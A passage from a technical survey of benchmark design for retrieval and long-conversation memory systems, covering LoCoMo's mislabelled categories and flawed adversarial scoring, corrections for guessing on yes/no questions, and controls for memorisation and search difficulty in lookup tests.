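The LoCoMo paper names five question types, but the data file only numbers them, and in a different order. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025) describe the mismatch in an appendix to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*. *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) warns that other studies have matched names to the wrong numbers, and infers the correct match from the number of questions in each category. Both papers call the 282 questions in category 1 multi-hop, as does *H-Mem+* (Zeng,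 Huang and colleagues, 2026), but *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) calls them single-hop.

*Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) appears to use a third set of names. Its results table omits the number of questions in each category, but this can be inferred from the percentages. One "single-hop" score is 32.40%, which matches 104 correct answers out of 321, and no whole number of correct answers out of 282, 96 or 841 gives that percentage. Its "single-hop" questions are therefore almost certainly the 321 that other studies call temporal.

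| Number in the data | Questions | Order in the LoCoMo paper | Zeng and colleagues | Tanguturi | *Goal-Oriented Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
| 2 | 321 | Multi-hop | Temporal | Temporal | Single-hop |
| 3 | 96 | Temporal | Open-domain | Open-domain | Temporal |
| 4 | 841 | Open-domain | Single-hop | Narrative comprehension | Open-domain |
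| 5 | 446 | Adversarial | Adversarial | Refusal | Left out |

The gold evidence supports the label "multi-hop" for the 282 questions, but only in a weak sense. Tanguturi describes them as lookups of one stated fact and notes that 65% begin with "what", but the first word does not show how many facts a question needs. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026), for example, quotes a LoCoMo question that asks what Jon and Gina have in common, which requires facts about both.

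*PRISM* (2026) reports a hand check of 50 of the 282 questions and estimates from it that only about 17 of the full set (95% confidence interval 6 to 47) need a bridge, a fact found in one place that leads to the next. Most are therefore synthesis questions rather than chained ones, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a system can follow a chain.

*PRISM* also found that 73.4% of the 1,540 questions in categories 1 to 4 cite a single piece of evidence, which leaves about 410 that cite several. Category 1 has only 282 questions, so at least 128 of these must be in other categories.

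### How a swapped label reverses a conclusion

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 memory systems on LoCoMo. In its results with GPT-4o mini, the Mem0 system ranks third on open-domain questions, which in LoCoMo require inferences beyond what the speakers said, and last on multi-hop questions. Mem0 therefore seems good at inference and poor at combining facts.

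Mem0's overall score shows that its category labels are wrong. The overall score should equal the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each. Under the usual names, Mem0's four scores give 62.1%, but the table reports 66.88%. They give exactly 66.88% if "open-domain" refers to the category with 841 questions, "single-hop" to the one with 282 and "multi-hop" to the one with 96. The other systems' category scores match their reported overall scores under the usual names.

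| Questions | Label in the comparison table | Mem0's score | Usual label | Mem0 when Bao and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 841 | Open-domain | 72.93% | Single-hop | 77.05% |
| 282 | Single-hop | 67.13% | Multi-hop | 63.24% |
| 321 | Temporal | 55.51% | Temporal | 49.74% |
| 96 | Multi-hop | 51.15% | Open-domain | 53.47% |

With the labels corrected, Mem0 comes ninth on both open-domain and multi-hop questions. Its best category is single-hop, as it was in a separate run by Bao and colleagues. The error probably comes from *Mem0* (2025), the developers' paper, which reports scores for categories with these four names.

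The same table gives results with GPT-4.1 mini, where Mem0's labels are correct and its open-domain score is 50.00%. Changing the language model lowered Mem0's score on these questions by about one percentage point, but the incorrect labels in the other results make the drop look like 23 points.

### The adversarial questions

LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions ask for information that is not in the conversations, so a system should decline to answer. Tanguturi found that 444 of them have an empty reference answer. Zep, which sells a memory system, writes that the missing answers forced it and Mem0 to exclude the category. Zheng and colleagues also exclude it, as does *Mnemosyne* (Jonelagadda, Hahn and colleagues, 2025).

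Studies that keep these questions can get very different scores depending on their scoring software. Tanguturi found that a scoring script in Mem0's code marks every response wrong if the reference answer is empty, so a correct refusal scores zero, just as an invented answer does. The developers of another system, AutoMem, found that their own script was awarding 100% in this category. The script also looked for dates in the questions instead of the reference answers, and fixing that bug raised their score on temporal questions from 22.2% to 92.06%.

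Including the adversarial questions changes an overall score even if the script works. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo* page reports 77.0% for its system on all 1,986 questions and 73.8% without them. Only the second figure is comparable with scores from studies that leave them out.

The questions can still be used without reference answers, because nearly all of them should be refused. Zeng and colleagues count refusals and report them separately. One system correctly refused 396 of the 446 questions, the most of any they tested. On the other 1,540 questions, it scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answers, so it may have refused correctly because it rarely found an answer to any question.

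### The 6.4% error estimate

Petrov and colleagues write that label errors affect about 6.4% of LoCoMo, citing a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports the same figure, counting 99 errors in the 1,540 non-adversarial questions. These errors are wrong reference answers, so the figure does not measure how many questions are in the wrong category.

One reference answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the car appears in the conversation only as "this beauty" and in the picture's caption as a red sports car. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Jonelagadda and colleagues found a question about what John's degree might be in. The expected answers include political science, but he shares a certificate for a degree in graphic design.

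Penfield Labs estimates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%, because it would lose points wherever the reference answer is wrong. Bao and colleagues report 93.70% for their own system. Either the judge is lenient, or the system sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Penfield Labs found evidence of leniency. It submitted deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and a commonly used judge accepted 63% of them. Differences of a point or two between leading systems on LoCoMo therefore mean very little.

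### Audits to run before testing a model

1. Count the questions under each category number in the data file, and read at least ten from each. Publish the number, name, definition and count together, so that other people cannot confuse them.
2. Repeat the two-person labelling check on the finished questions, especially if the categories are as fine as those that confused HieraRAG's annotators.
3. Have someone answer a sample of questions from the gold evidence alone, without seeing the reference answers. Investigate every disagreement, including any where both answers could be right.
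4. For each multi-hop question, check whether any single passage is enough to answer it. A language model can check the whole set, but people should recheck about 100 of the questions it accepts. If 90% of those are sound, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.
5. Search the whole collection for answers to the "unanswerable" questions. Filice and colleagues left this type out of their comparison because they could not guarantee that no document held the answer. TRIAD avoids the problem by controlling which passages the model receives, but this does not test the search.
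6. Ask the questions closed-book, and set aside those that a model can answer from memory.
7. Give the scoring script some responses whose correct scores are known: the reference answer, a paraphrase of it, a wrong answer on the right topic, a refusal and an empty string. Do this for every category, since a script may work for lookups and fail on refusals.
8. Run the search on the generated questions and on a few dozen written by people who have not seen the passages. If it finds nearly all the evidence for the generated questions and much less for the others, the generated set is too easy for comparing searches.
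9. Before comparing new results with published scores, check that the published category scores, weighted by the number of questions, add up to the published overall score.

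## Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions are the easiest kind to score. A program compares the first word of the response with the answer key, so the test needs neither a human grader nor an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers). Tang and Yang limited the answers in *MultiHop-RAG* to "yes", "no", names and words like "before" so that they could measure accuracy this simply. However, a model can often get a yes/no question right by luck.

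Yes/no questions are good for catching errors that reverse an answer. A model that overlooks the "not" in "customers may not repair their own meters" will tell a customer that they may repair their own meter. Tang and Yang read the wrong answers of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and found that it mishandled negation in comparison questions. Yes/no questions also catch ignored conditions, for example when a model says that a customer who applied in July can get a rebate that closed in June. If the correct answer is yes to some questions and no to others, the test can also show whether a model leans towards one answer.

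### BoolQ and natural questions

The best-known yes/no test is BoolQ. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted questions from people who did not know the answer, because annotators who write statements about a text they have just read tend to produce easy ones. They started from anonymised Google searches that began with one of 13 words, such as "is", "did" or "can", and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then decided whether the question was clear and factual, looked for a passage on the page that answered it, and marked the answer. The dataset leaves out questions that the page could not answer.

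The BoolQ dataset contains about 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a passage of roughly 100 words. Always answering "yes" scored 62%. The best model, a version of BERT first trained on pairs of sentences that agree or contradict each other, scored 80.4%.

Clark and colleagues measured human accuracy at 90% by comparing the annotators' answers with their own on 110 questions. Of the 11 disagreements, six were debatable and five were misreadings. Since the annotators' answers are also the answer key, a score much above 90% may partly reflect agreement with the annotators' mistakes.

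BoolQ proved hard because few of its questions are simple lookups. Clark and colleagues found that only 39% of the questions they analysed could be answered by recognising a paraphrase. People who want a simple fact, such as a date of birth, usually ask for it directly, and they tend to save yes/no questions for more complicated matters. The passages also rarely contain explicit denials. For example, to answer whether the sea snake is the most venomous snake, a model has to infer "no" from a statement that the inland taipan's venom is the most toxic.

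BERT trained on the questions without the passages scored 64.5%, barely above the 62.2% from always answering "yes" to the same questions. It could therefore learn very little about the answers from the wording alone. Anyone who generates yes/no questions can run a similar check.

### Correcting for guessing

Suppose half the answers in a test are "yes", and a model knows a share k of them and guesses the rest. It gets half its guesses right, so its score is

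S = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2S − 1.

A model that scores 80% therefore answered 60% of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 60% answered only 20% without guessing.

An unbalanced answer key raises the score a model can get by guessing. If a share p of the answers are "yes", a model that can answer a share k of the questions and answers "yes" to the rest scores S = k + (1 − k)p, so k = (S − p)/(1 − p).

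| Share of "yes" answers | Score for always saying "yes" | Share known at a score of 80% | Share known at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 62%, as in BoolQ | 62% | 47% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 50% |

The last row is realistic, because Clark and colleagues found that 80% of the answers were "yes" in two older sources of yes/no questions, QuAC and MS MARCO.

These formulas treat every wrong answer as an unlucky guess. A model that reads the water company's 2024 report by mistake will confidently answer "no" when asked whether leakage was below 16% in 2025. Errors like this push the score below what guessing would give, so the formulas underestimate how many questions the model can answer correctly without guessing.

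Balanced accuracy corrects for an answer key with unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers by averaging the model's accuracy on the two groups of questions. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of each group and guesses "yes" with probability g on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)g on the "yes" group and k + (1 − k)(1 − g) on the "no" group. The average is k + (1 − k)/2 for any g, so k = 2S − 1 applies again, with S as the balanced accuracy.

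Balanced accuracy can still hide a strong bias toward yes or no. A model with, say, 95% accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and 45% on those whose answer is no has the same balanced accuracy, 70%, as a model with 70% on both. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) therefore reports the lower of the two accuracies, called the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero.

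Testers can also write questions in flipped pairs, such as "Was leakage below 16% in 2025?" and "Was leakage above 16% in 2025?", and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" then scores zero. Guessing each answer independently at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average, while a model that invents a leakage figure and answers both questions from it might get half right. A model that can answer 60% of the pairs without guessing could therefore score anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how it guesses on the rest.

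### Contrast sets

A contrast set extends the pair to several edited versions of one test item. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts make small changes by hand, most of which change the right answer. The experts do not use a model to choose the edits, because that would tailor the set to that model's weaknesses.

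One BoolQ passage says that the White House has been the home of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The original question asks whether the president lives there, and the edited one asks whether George Washington did. Both questions match the passage's topic, but answering the second requires using the date. One annotator wrote 339 edited questions for 70 originals and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in all.

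After training on BoolQ, RoBERTa, a strong model at the time, scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited questions. It answered every question correctly in only 59% of the sets. The margin of error for that figure is about 12 percentage points because there were few sets.

The edited questions may have been harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four other datasets by answering the items themselves, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They did not report the same check for BoolQ, so difficulty could account for some of RoBERTa's 15-point drop. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

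RoBERTa's scores are outdated, but the method works for any model. Testers who control the documents can edit them too. For example, changing the 2025 leakage figure from 15% to 17% reverses the correct answer to the threshold question, and a model that still answers "yes" is not using the report.

### Which way models lean

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, a habit called acquiescence bias. Recent evidence is mixed on whether language models also lean towards "yes".

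Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models differently worded questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void", and a yes/no version asked whether it was valid, so that "no" corresponded to the second option. On the English texts, the yes/no wording raised the number of such answers by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes/no version.

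Braun also asked whether the models disagreed that a clause was valid, so that "no" now meant "valid", the first option in the neutral version. On the English texts, all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen that option. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen it 2,129 times and said "no" 1,476 times. The English answers therefore shifted towards the second option, whichever word expressed it. Braun infers a preference for the word "no" because four of the five models said it more often than they had chosen the second option, but the answers do not establish this preference, since "no" now corresponded to the first option. The German and Polish texts showed no consistent direction.

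Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards the word "no" and studied when it occurs. They asked the same questions in a yes/no format and as a choice between two written-out options. For each format, they subtracted accuracy on "yes" items from accuracy on "no" items:

Δ = accuracy on "no" items − accuracy on "yes" items.

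The bias score is half the difference between Δ for the yes/no format and Δ for the two options. This separates a preference for the word "no" from a tendency to reject the proposition.

They also used a closed-book test to sort the questions by each model's existing knowledge. The bias was strongest where the model had no relevant knowledge. Supplying relevant text or an "I don't know" option generally reduced it, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it.

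If a RAG system's search misses the right passage and the model defaults to "no", its answer is still marked correct whenever the correct answer is "no". A test with mostly "no" answers could therefore give a high score to a system that searches poorly, though Song and colleagues did not test this.

In July 2026, Hasan and colleagues reported results for 29 models on 14,320 short logic questions, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to be at a party "might" be there. Most models had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no", and only nine had a competence floor above chance. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between wordings of the same negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". Part of that gap may come from ambiguity, since "Is it not correct that...?" often invites a "yes" in everyday English.

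The questions in Hasan's test involve no documents, and Braun and Song used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results don't show how strongly the latest models favor one answer when they work from documents. Testers should measure this for each model by reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

A model can lean towards "yes" or "no" for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a one-word answer reflects the model's verdict, its preference for a word and the order in which the prompt lists the options. A single flipped pair cannot separate these influences. Repeating some questions with "no" listed first, and others with the options labelled A and B, would help show which one matters.

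### Yes/no answers in other categories

Yes/no questions are common even in tests without a yes/no category. In *MultiHop-RAG*, 56% of the questions (1,439 of 2,556) are comparison or temporal questions, and a guess at one of these often has a 50% chance of being right.

If all 1,439 questions had two equally common answers, a program that guessed at random on each and got the rest wrong would score about 32% on the 2,255 answerable questions. Llama 2 70B also scored 32% on those questions in 2024, with the gold evidence in its prompt. Its score is therefore no evidence that it could combine facts from several articles, though it does not prove that the model was guessing.

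Guessing can also change which of two question categories has the higher score. Suppose a model scores 75% on comparison questions with balanced yes/no answers and 60% on inference questions, whose answers are names. Correcting for guessing lowers the comparison score to 50%, but the inference score stays at nearly 60% because names are hard to guess.

An answer can be easy to guess even when it isn't "yes" or "no". For example, "Which report gives the lower leakage figure, 2024 or 2025?" has only two possible answers, whereas the answer to "By how many points did leakage fall?" is much harder to guess.

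### TRIAD's low yes/no scores

Since guessing helps, yes/no questions should score higher than open ones of similar difficulty. Brehme and Jatowt found the opposite with TRIAD, their program for generating multi-hop questions:

| Question type | Correctness, yes/no | Correctness, open | Recall, yes/no | Recall, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.289 | 0.390 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Intersection | 0.383 | 0.583 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
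| Composition | 0.318 | 0.478 | 0.806 | 0.778 |

Recall differed by less than 0.03 between the two formats, so the search does not explain the gap. Brehme and Jatowt do not offer a cause, but the scoring method is a plausible one.

They used the answer correctness metric from Ragas, a software package for evaluating RAG systems. According to Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the metric counts the statements that the response and the reference share (TP), those only in the response (FP) and those only in the reference (FN). It then calculates

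F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)).

The final score is a weighted average of F1 and the similarity between the two texts' embeddings. By default, Ragas weights F1 at 0.75 and similarity at 0.25.

In the examples that Brehme and Jatowt publish, the reference for a yes/no question is just "Yes" or "No". If the reference for "Was leakage below 16% in 2025?" is "Yes", the metric could treat four responses as follows, using assumed similarity values.

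| Response | How the judge might count statements | F1 | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | One match | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "Yes. Leakage was 15%." | "Yes" matches; the figure is extra | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| "Yes. Leakage was 15%." | Nothing matches a bare "Yes" | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| "No" | No match | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

A correct answer with an explanation could therefore score lower than a wrong answer of one word.

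Short references alone would not produce the gap, because TRIAD's open questions also have them. The reference for one open question is "Cetus", the name of a constellation. A correct response to it will contain that word, so the judge has something specific to match, which a reference of "Yes" does not provide. This explanation is an inference from the formula and the examples.

The yes/no questions may also have been harder, since TRIAD generated the two formats as separate questions, not as two versions of the same ones. One way to check would be to extract the "yes" or "no" from each saved response and compare it with the key. If the yes/no scores then rose well above the scores on the open questions, the metric would be the likely cause of the original result.

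Measures of word overlap have a similar weakness. Soni and colleagues used one to grade answers to REPolicyQA, their set of questions about US energy policies. Without documents, Llama 3 8B scored 0.18 on yes/no questions, far below the expected score for one-word guesses. A ten-word response that begins with a correct "Yes" would also score 0.18 against a reference of "Yes", because nine of its words are extra. Long answers may account for much of the low score.

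After training on 10,000 REPolicyQA questions, the model scored 0.76 on yes/no questions without documents and 0.85 with them. On factual questions, the documents raised its score much more, from 0.15 to 0.53. Soni and colleagues say the training taught the model about the subject. The training may also have taught it to reply in one word and to choose the more common answer, so the score of 0.85 is weak evidence that the model reads the policies well.

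### "Yes, if" and "the documents do not say"

Some yes/no questions have no correct one-word answer, such as whether a household qualifies for a rebate that has a deadline. On REPolicyQA's conditional questions, the trained model scored 0.79 and 0.33, but the results table does not define these two figures. They could measure word overlap and exact matches, or the verdict and its conditions. Either way, the model was partly right much more often than completely right.

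For conditional questions, the reference answer should list the verdict and each condition, and the grader should score them separately. Testers who want to keep one-word scoring can put the customer's circumstances in the question. For example, they can ask "I installed the equipment a week before the deadline. Do I qualify?" and then ask the same question with "after" instead of "before". A model that ignores the deadline will get one question in this flipped pair wrong.

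Yes/no questions need a third option, "the documents do not say", whenever the evidence might not settle the answer. TRIAD's checking model rejected a question about whether Epicurus founded his school before Democritus coined atomic theory, because the passages dated only the first event. A model could correctly answer "no" from general knowledge, but under a documents-only rule it should abstain. Fact-checking tests have long made this distinction. For example, FEVER, a 2018 dataset that Tang and Yang describe, labels claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

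A reader can sometimes answer "no" because the passage omits something it would have mentioned if it were true. About 7% of the BoolQ questions that Clark and colleagues analysed depend on this kind of inference. One asks whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage says that the daughter competed in the trials, and the annotator inferred that it would have said so if she had made the team.

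Inferring "no" from a missing entry is risky in a company's files. If a complete staff list for Eastgate omits the head of finance, that supports answering "no" when asked whether she works there, but the notice placing Tom Vale at the depot doesn't, because it was only meant to cover him. The test's instructions should state when a missing entry counts as "no", and the answer key should follow the same rule.

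If "yes", "no" and "the documents don't say" are equally common answers, a random guess is right a third of the time, so a model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80%. Testers should report accuracy for each of the three answers, because a model that never answers "the documents don't say" can still score 67%.

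## Single-hop questions

A single-hop question, or lookup, such as "What was leakage in 2025?", can be answered from one passage. The model doesn't have to combine facts or calculate anything, so a wrong answer usually means that the search missed the passage or the model misread it.

### SQuAD and word overlap

Many lookup tests follow the design of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and had them write up to five questions about each paragraph. The workers also highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. The resulting 107,785 questions were all meant to be answerable, but SQuAD 2.0 later added unanswerable ones.

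The instructions discouraged copying, but the workers had the paragraph in front of them, and many of their questions still resembled the sentence with the answer. For example, one worker asked who "went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and the answer was in a sentence about students who "thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak". A simple statistical model that relied on matching words and grammar picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell as the question's grammar differed more from the sentence's, while people's accuracy stayed the same.

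Picking the exact words was harder. The model scored 51.0% for overlap with the reference answers, while people scored 86.8%. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that another model had reached 77.8% within months.

SQuAD gives the model the right paragraph, so it doesn't test search. When testers reuse its questions to search a whole collection, the words that the questions share with their passages help again. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues found that a keyword search ranked the right passage in the top five for 85% of SQuAD 2.0's single-fact questions, compared with 49% for Natural Questions, which came from people searching Google. The two collections also differ in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

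### What makes a lookup hard

**Different wording.** In the HieraRAG experiments, distant wording lowered scores more than complexity did. A larger test points the same way. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other files for an invented software company. They wrote 175 lookups that shared some keywords with the gold document and 125 that described the same kind of fact in a roundabout way. GPT-5.4 answered them with three kinds of search:

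| Search | Shared keywords: correct | Shared keywords: document found | Reworded: correct | Reworded: document found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 79.4% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Vectors | 50.3% | 48.6% | 32.8% | 24.8% |
| Agent with file-search commands | 65.7% | 61.7% | 42.4% | 29.6% |

In most cases, accuracy stays close to the share of documents found, which suggests that most of the errors came from the search. Vector search came last, although it should cope best with rewording. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models, which are trained on public text, capture little about a company's codenames and acronyms.

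Rewording a question can also turn a lookup into a test of general knowledge. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a test whose questions share almost no words with the evidence. If, in the text, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is who has been to Dresden, answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

A search for one company report tends to return others with near-duplicate passages. Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each document and its ten nearest neighbours averaged 0.83 both in their collection and in a real company's files, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages.

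Similar passages also mislead the model that reads them. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, put five irrelevant documents in each prompt and varied how closely they related to the subject of the question. On Chinese questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.3% when all five were unrelated and 80.8% when four were closely related. The larger 72B version fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%, and the drops were smaller in English. Asked when Mozart performed a piece, GPT-4o once gave the date of another musician's performance.

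Some single-hop questions include a condition, such as a date, that determines the answer. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) introduced *ECT-QA*, which has questions about companies' calls with investors. *post-graph-rag* (2026) indexed 16 consecutive quarters of these calls for each of six companies. A figure such as free cash flow therefore has 16 values per company, and only the date in the question identifies the right one.

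Adding a condition to a question doesn't always lower the score. Sun and colleagues included 30 questions in which a condition singles out one of several relevant documents, and 76.7% of the answers were correct with each of the three search methods. Vector search scored far higher on these questions than on ordinary lookups, perhaps because the condition gives it more to match. With 30 questions, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

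**Tables.** A number in a table means little without its row and column headings, and a program that splits documents into passages may separate the number from its headings. SQuAD avoided this problem by removing tables. FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings averaging 143 pages, includes many about single line items. But as *AgenticRAG* (2026) explains, these often also require a calculation, so a low score doesn't show that the model misread the table. Testers can isolate the effect of the table format by asking the same question twice, with the fact given once in a table and once in a sentence.

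### Length, position and collection size

A model may miss a fact stated in a long prompt. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) measured this by placing a SQuAD paragraph among others in a prompt of about 128,000 words. On 100 questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 and the weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.56. All the models did worse on a similar task with multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, where the best score was 0.70.

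Some of GPT-4.1's errors may be due to ambiguous questions. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote each question for a single paragraph, so a question can have several answers when the model is given a thousand paragraphs. One question, for example, is which Shakespeare scholar is "currently on the faculty", with no university named. Running the same questions with only the gold paragraph would show how many errors are due to length.

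Other studies also suggest that length itself lowers accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy drops in longer prompts even when the model can retrieve the evidence. Chroma tested 18 models in 2025 and found them less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a vector search database, so it has a commercial interest in shorter prompts.

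Accuracy also depends on where the answer appears in the text, but studies differ on which position is worst. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest in the middle of the text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) found the last third of long transcripts hardest, mainly for small models. *Lost at the End* (2026) gave models ten text passages for answering questions about images. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% when the passage containing the answer came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. The gap was smaller for a larger model, but still present.

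The effect of the gold document's position varies, so testers should measure it for their own model. *Mixing Matters* (2026) offers a clean design, with ten prompts per question that contain the same nine irrelevant documents and differ only in where the gold document appears. Prompts without the gold document show how often the model answers correctly anyway, and prompts with only the gold document show whether it can answer the question at all.

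The size of the collection affects the search step, which comes before the model reads anything. Sun and colleagues tested search on samples of their collection, from 5,000 documents up to the full 511,962. As the collection grew, both keyword and vector search returned less of the gold evidence in their top ten results, because more documents resembled the right one.

*CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains four invented firms, with 353, 3,925, 26,492 and 232,692 documents. A program simulates each firm's meetings, tasks and staff changes over 90 days, then generates emails and minutes from the record of the simulation. Answers come from database queries on that record, so they remain reliable even when a collection is too large for anyone to read.

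*CorporateBench* has 3,000 questions. A model can answer them from ten retrieved documents or by querying the database directly, and the gap between the two scores indicates how much finding and reading documents lowers its score. To measure lookup alone, testers should leave out the questions that need lists or counts. They should also compare the firms with care, because the firms differ in industry as well as size. Sampling from one collection, as Sun and colleagues did, isolates the effect of size better.

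### When the model already knows the answer

Memory is the main confound in a lookup test, because a model that already knows the answer can give it without using the document. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave five models SQuAD questions without the paragraphs, and most of the models still answered 25% to 32% of the questions correctly.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 lookups correctly with the documents and 70 without them. The 90% looks like strong evidence of reading, but 70 of the questions can't show whether the model read anything. The evidence comes from the other 30, and the two totals don't reveal how many of those it got right:

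| Where the ten errors fall | Right among the 70 it knew | Right among the 30 it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 30 | 70 | 20 (67%) |
| All among the 70 | 60 | 30 (100%) |

If a model answers a share C of the questions correctly without documents and a share D with them, the share it gets right only with documents is at least D − C and at most the smaller of D and 1 − C. For a model that scores 90% with documents and 70% without, that is between 20% and 30% of the test. A second model that scores 85% and 25% has a lower score with documents, but there is much better evidence that it reads them, since it needed them to answer at least 60% of the test correctly.

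Testers can replace these bounds with an exact figure by saving the result for each question. *RAG-Stress* (2026) splits its questions into those a model answers correctly closed-book and those it does not. If our first model got 27 of the 30 questions it failed closed-book right when given the document, its reading score would be 90% after all, but with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points instead of 6. To compare two models, testers should use the questions that both failed closed-book.

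### Three controls for memory

**A closed-book test** has five steps:

1. Remove the documents and keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tells the model to answer "using your own knowledge only".
2. Decide whether the model may guess. Allowing guesses catches facts that it half remembers, but also flags some questions that it got right by luck.
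3. Ask each question several times, or put it to several models, and grade the answers as in the main test.
4. Remove the questions that models answer correctly, or report them separately.
5. Repeat the test for every new model.

*RECON* (2026) posed 1,604 questions to three models, including GPT-5.1, and told them to abstain when unsure. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. Questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in, and a newer model may know the answers to more of the remaining 1,414.

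**Documents newer than the training data** prevent a model from having memorised the answers. Testers look up when each model's training data ends and collect documents published after the latest of those dates. They then choose new facts from these documents, because even a 2026 annual report may repeat old ones, such as the year the company was founded. They should still run a closed-book test, since a model might guess this year's leakage figure from last year's. As with YourBench, the protection lasts only until newer models train on the documents.

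**Invented entities or values** stay useful longer. Tan and colleagues take a fact from Wikipedia and replace its value with a placeholder, as in "Tom Vale is based at [depot]". A language model writes a document around the placeholder, adding other true facts about the subject. A program then fills in a value of the right kind, such as "Northgate", and the tested model answers a question about it. The program repeats this with two more values and averages the scores. A model that answers from memory gives the same depot each time, so it can match at most one of the three values.

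Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered roughly 30% of the items correctly with some values and incorrectly with others, so testing only one version of each of these items would have given a misleading result.

Changing a real fact in a document makes it conflict with the model's memory, and a model that sticks to the original fact may still read ordinary documents well. Wholly invented companies, like those of Sun and Hamilton, avoid this conflict, though generated files tend to be tidier than real ones. Changing only the names does little to prevent a model from answering from memory. One of the sample prompts in *HELM Long Context* is Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* with the Ramsay family renamed Bronwyn, and a model could easily recognise the novel and recall its plot.

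### Where lookup is near its ceiling

Models are now nearly perfect at finding a fact in the prompt when nothing else there resembles it. They do much worse when a search has to find the fact first, or when the question identifies the fact's source indirectly.

| Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two planted facts among unrelated ones, up to a million characters | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | At least 98% |
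| Facts that changed during a long chat history | Gemini 3.6 Flash with *post-graph-rag* | 94.9% |
| Placeholder values among nine irrelevant documents, in English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% |
| Shared-keyword lookup in about 500,000 documents | GPT-5.4 with BM25 | 79.4% |
| Question about one of 11 research papers in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 out of 1 |
| Reworded lookup in about 500,000 documents | GPT-5.4 with BM25 | 44.8% |

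The first and fifth rows come from Banerjee and colleagues. Each question about the planted facts needs two of them, so in that respect it is harder than a lookup. In the research-paper task, each question identifies the paper only by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 on this task, slightly below Opus. Both scores are rough because they rest on 38 questions, some of which need more than one paragraph. Both models did worse, at 0.54 and 0.57, when a search supplied three paragraphs instead of the full papers.

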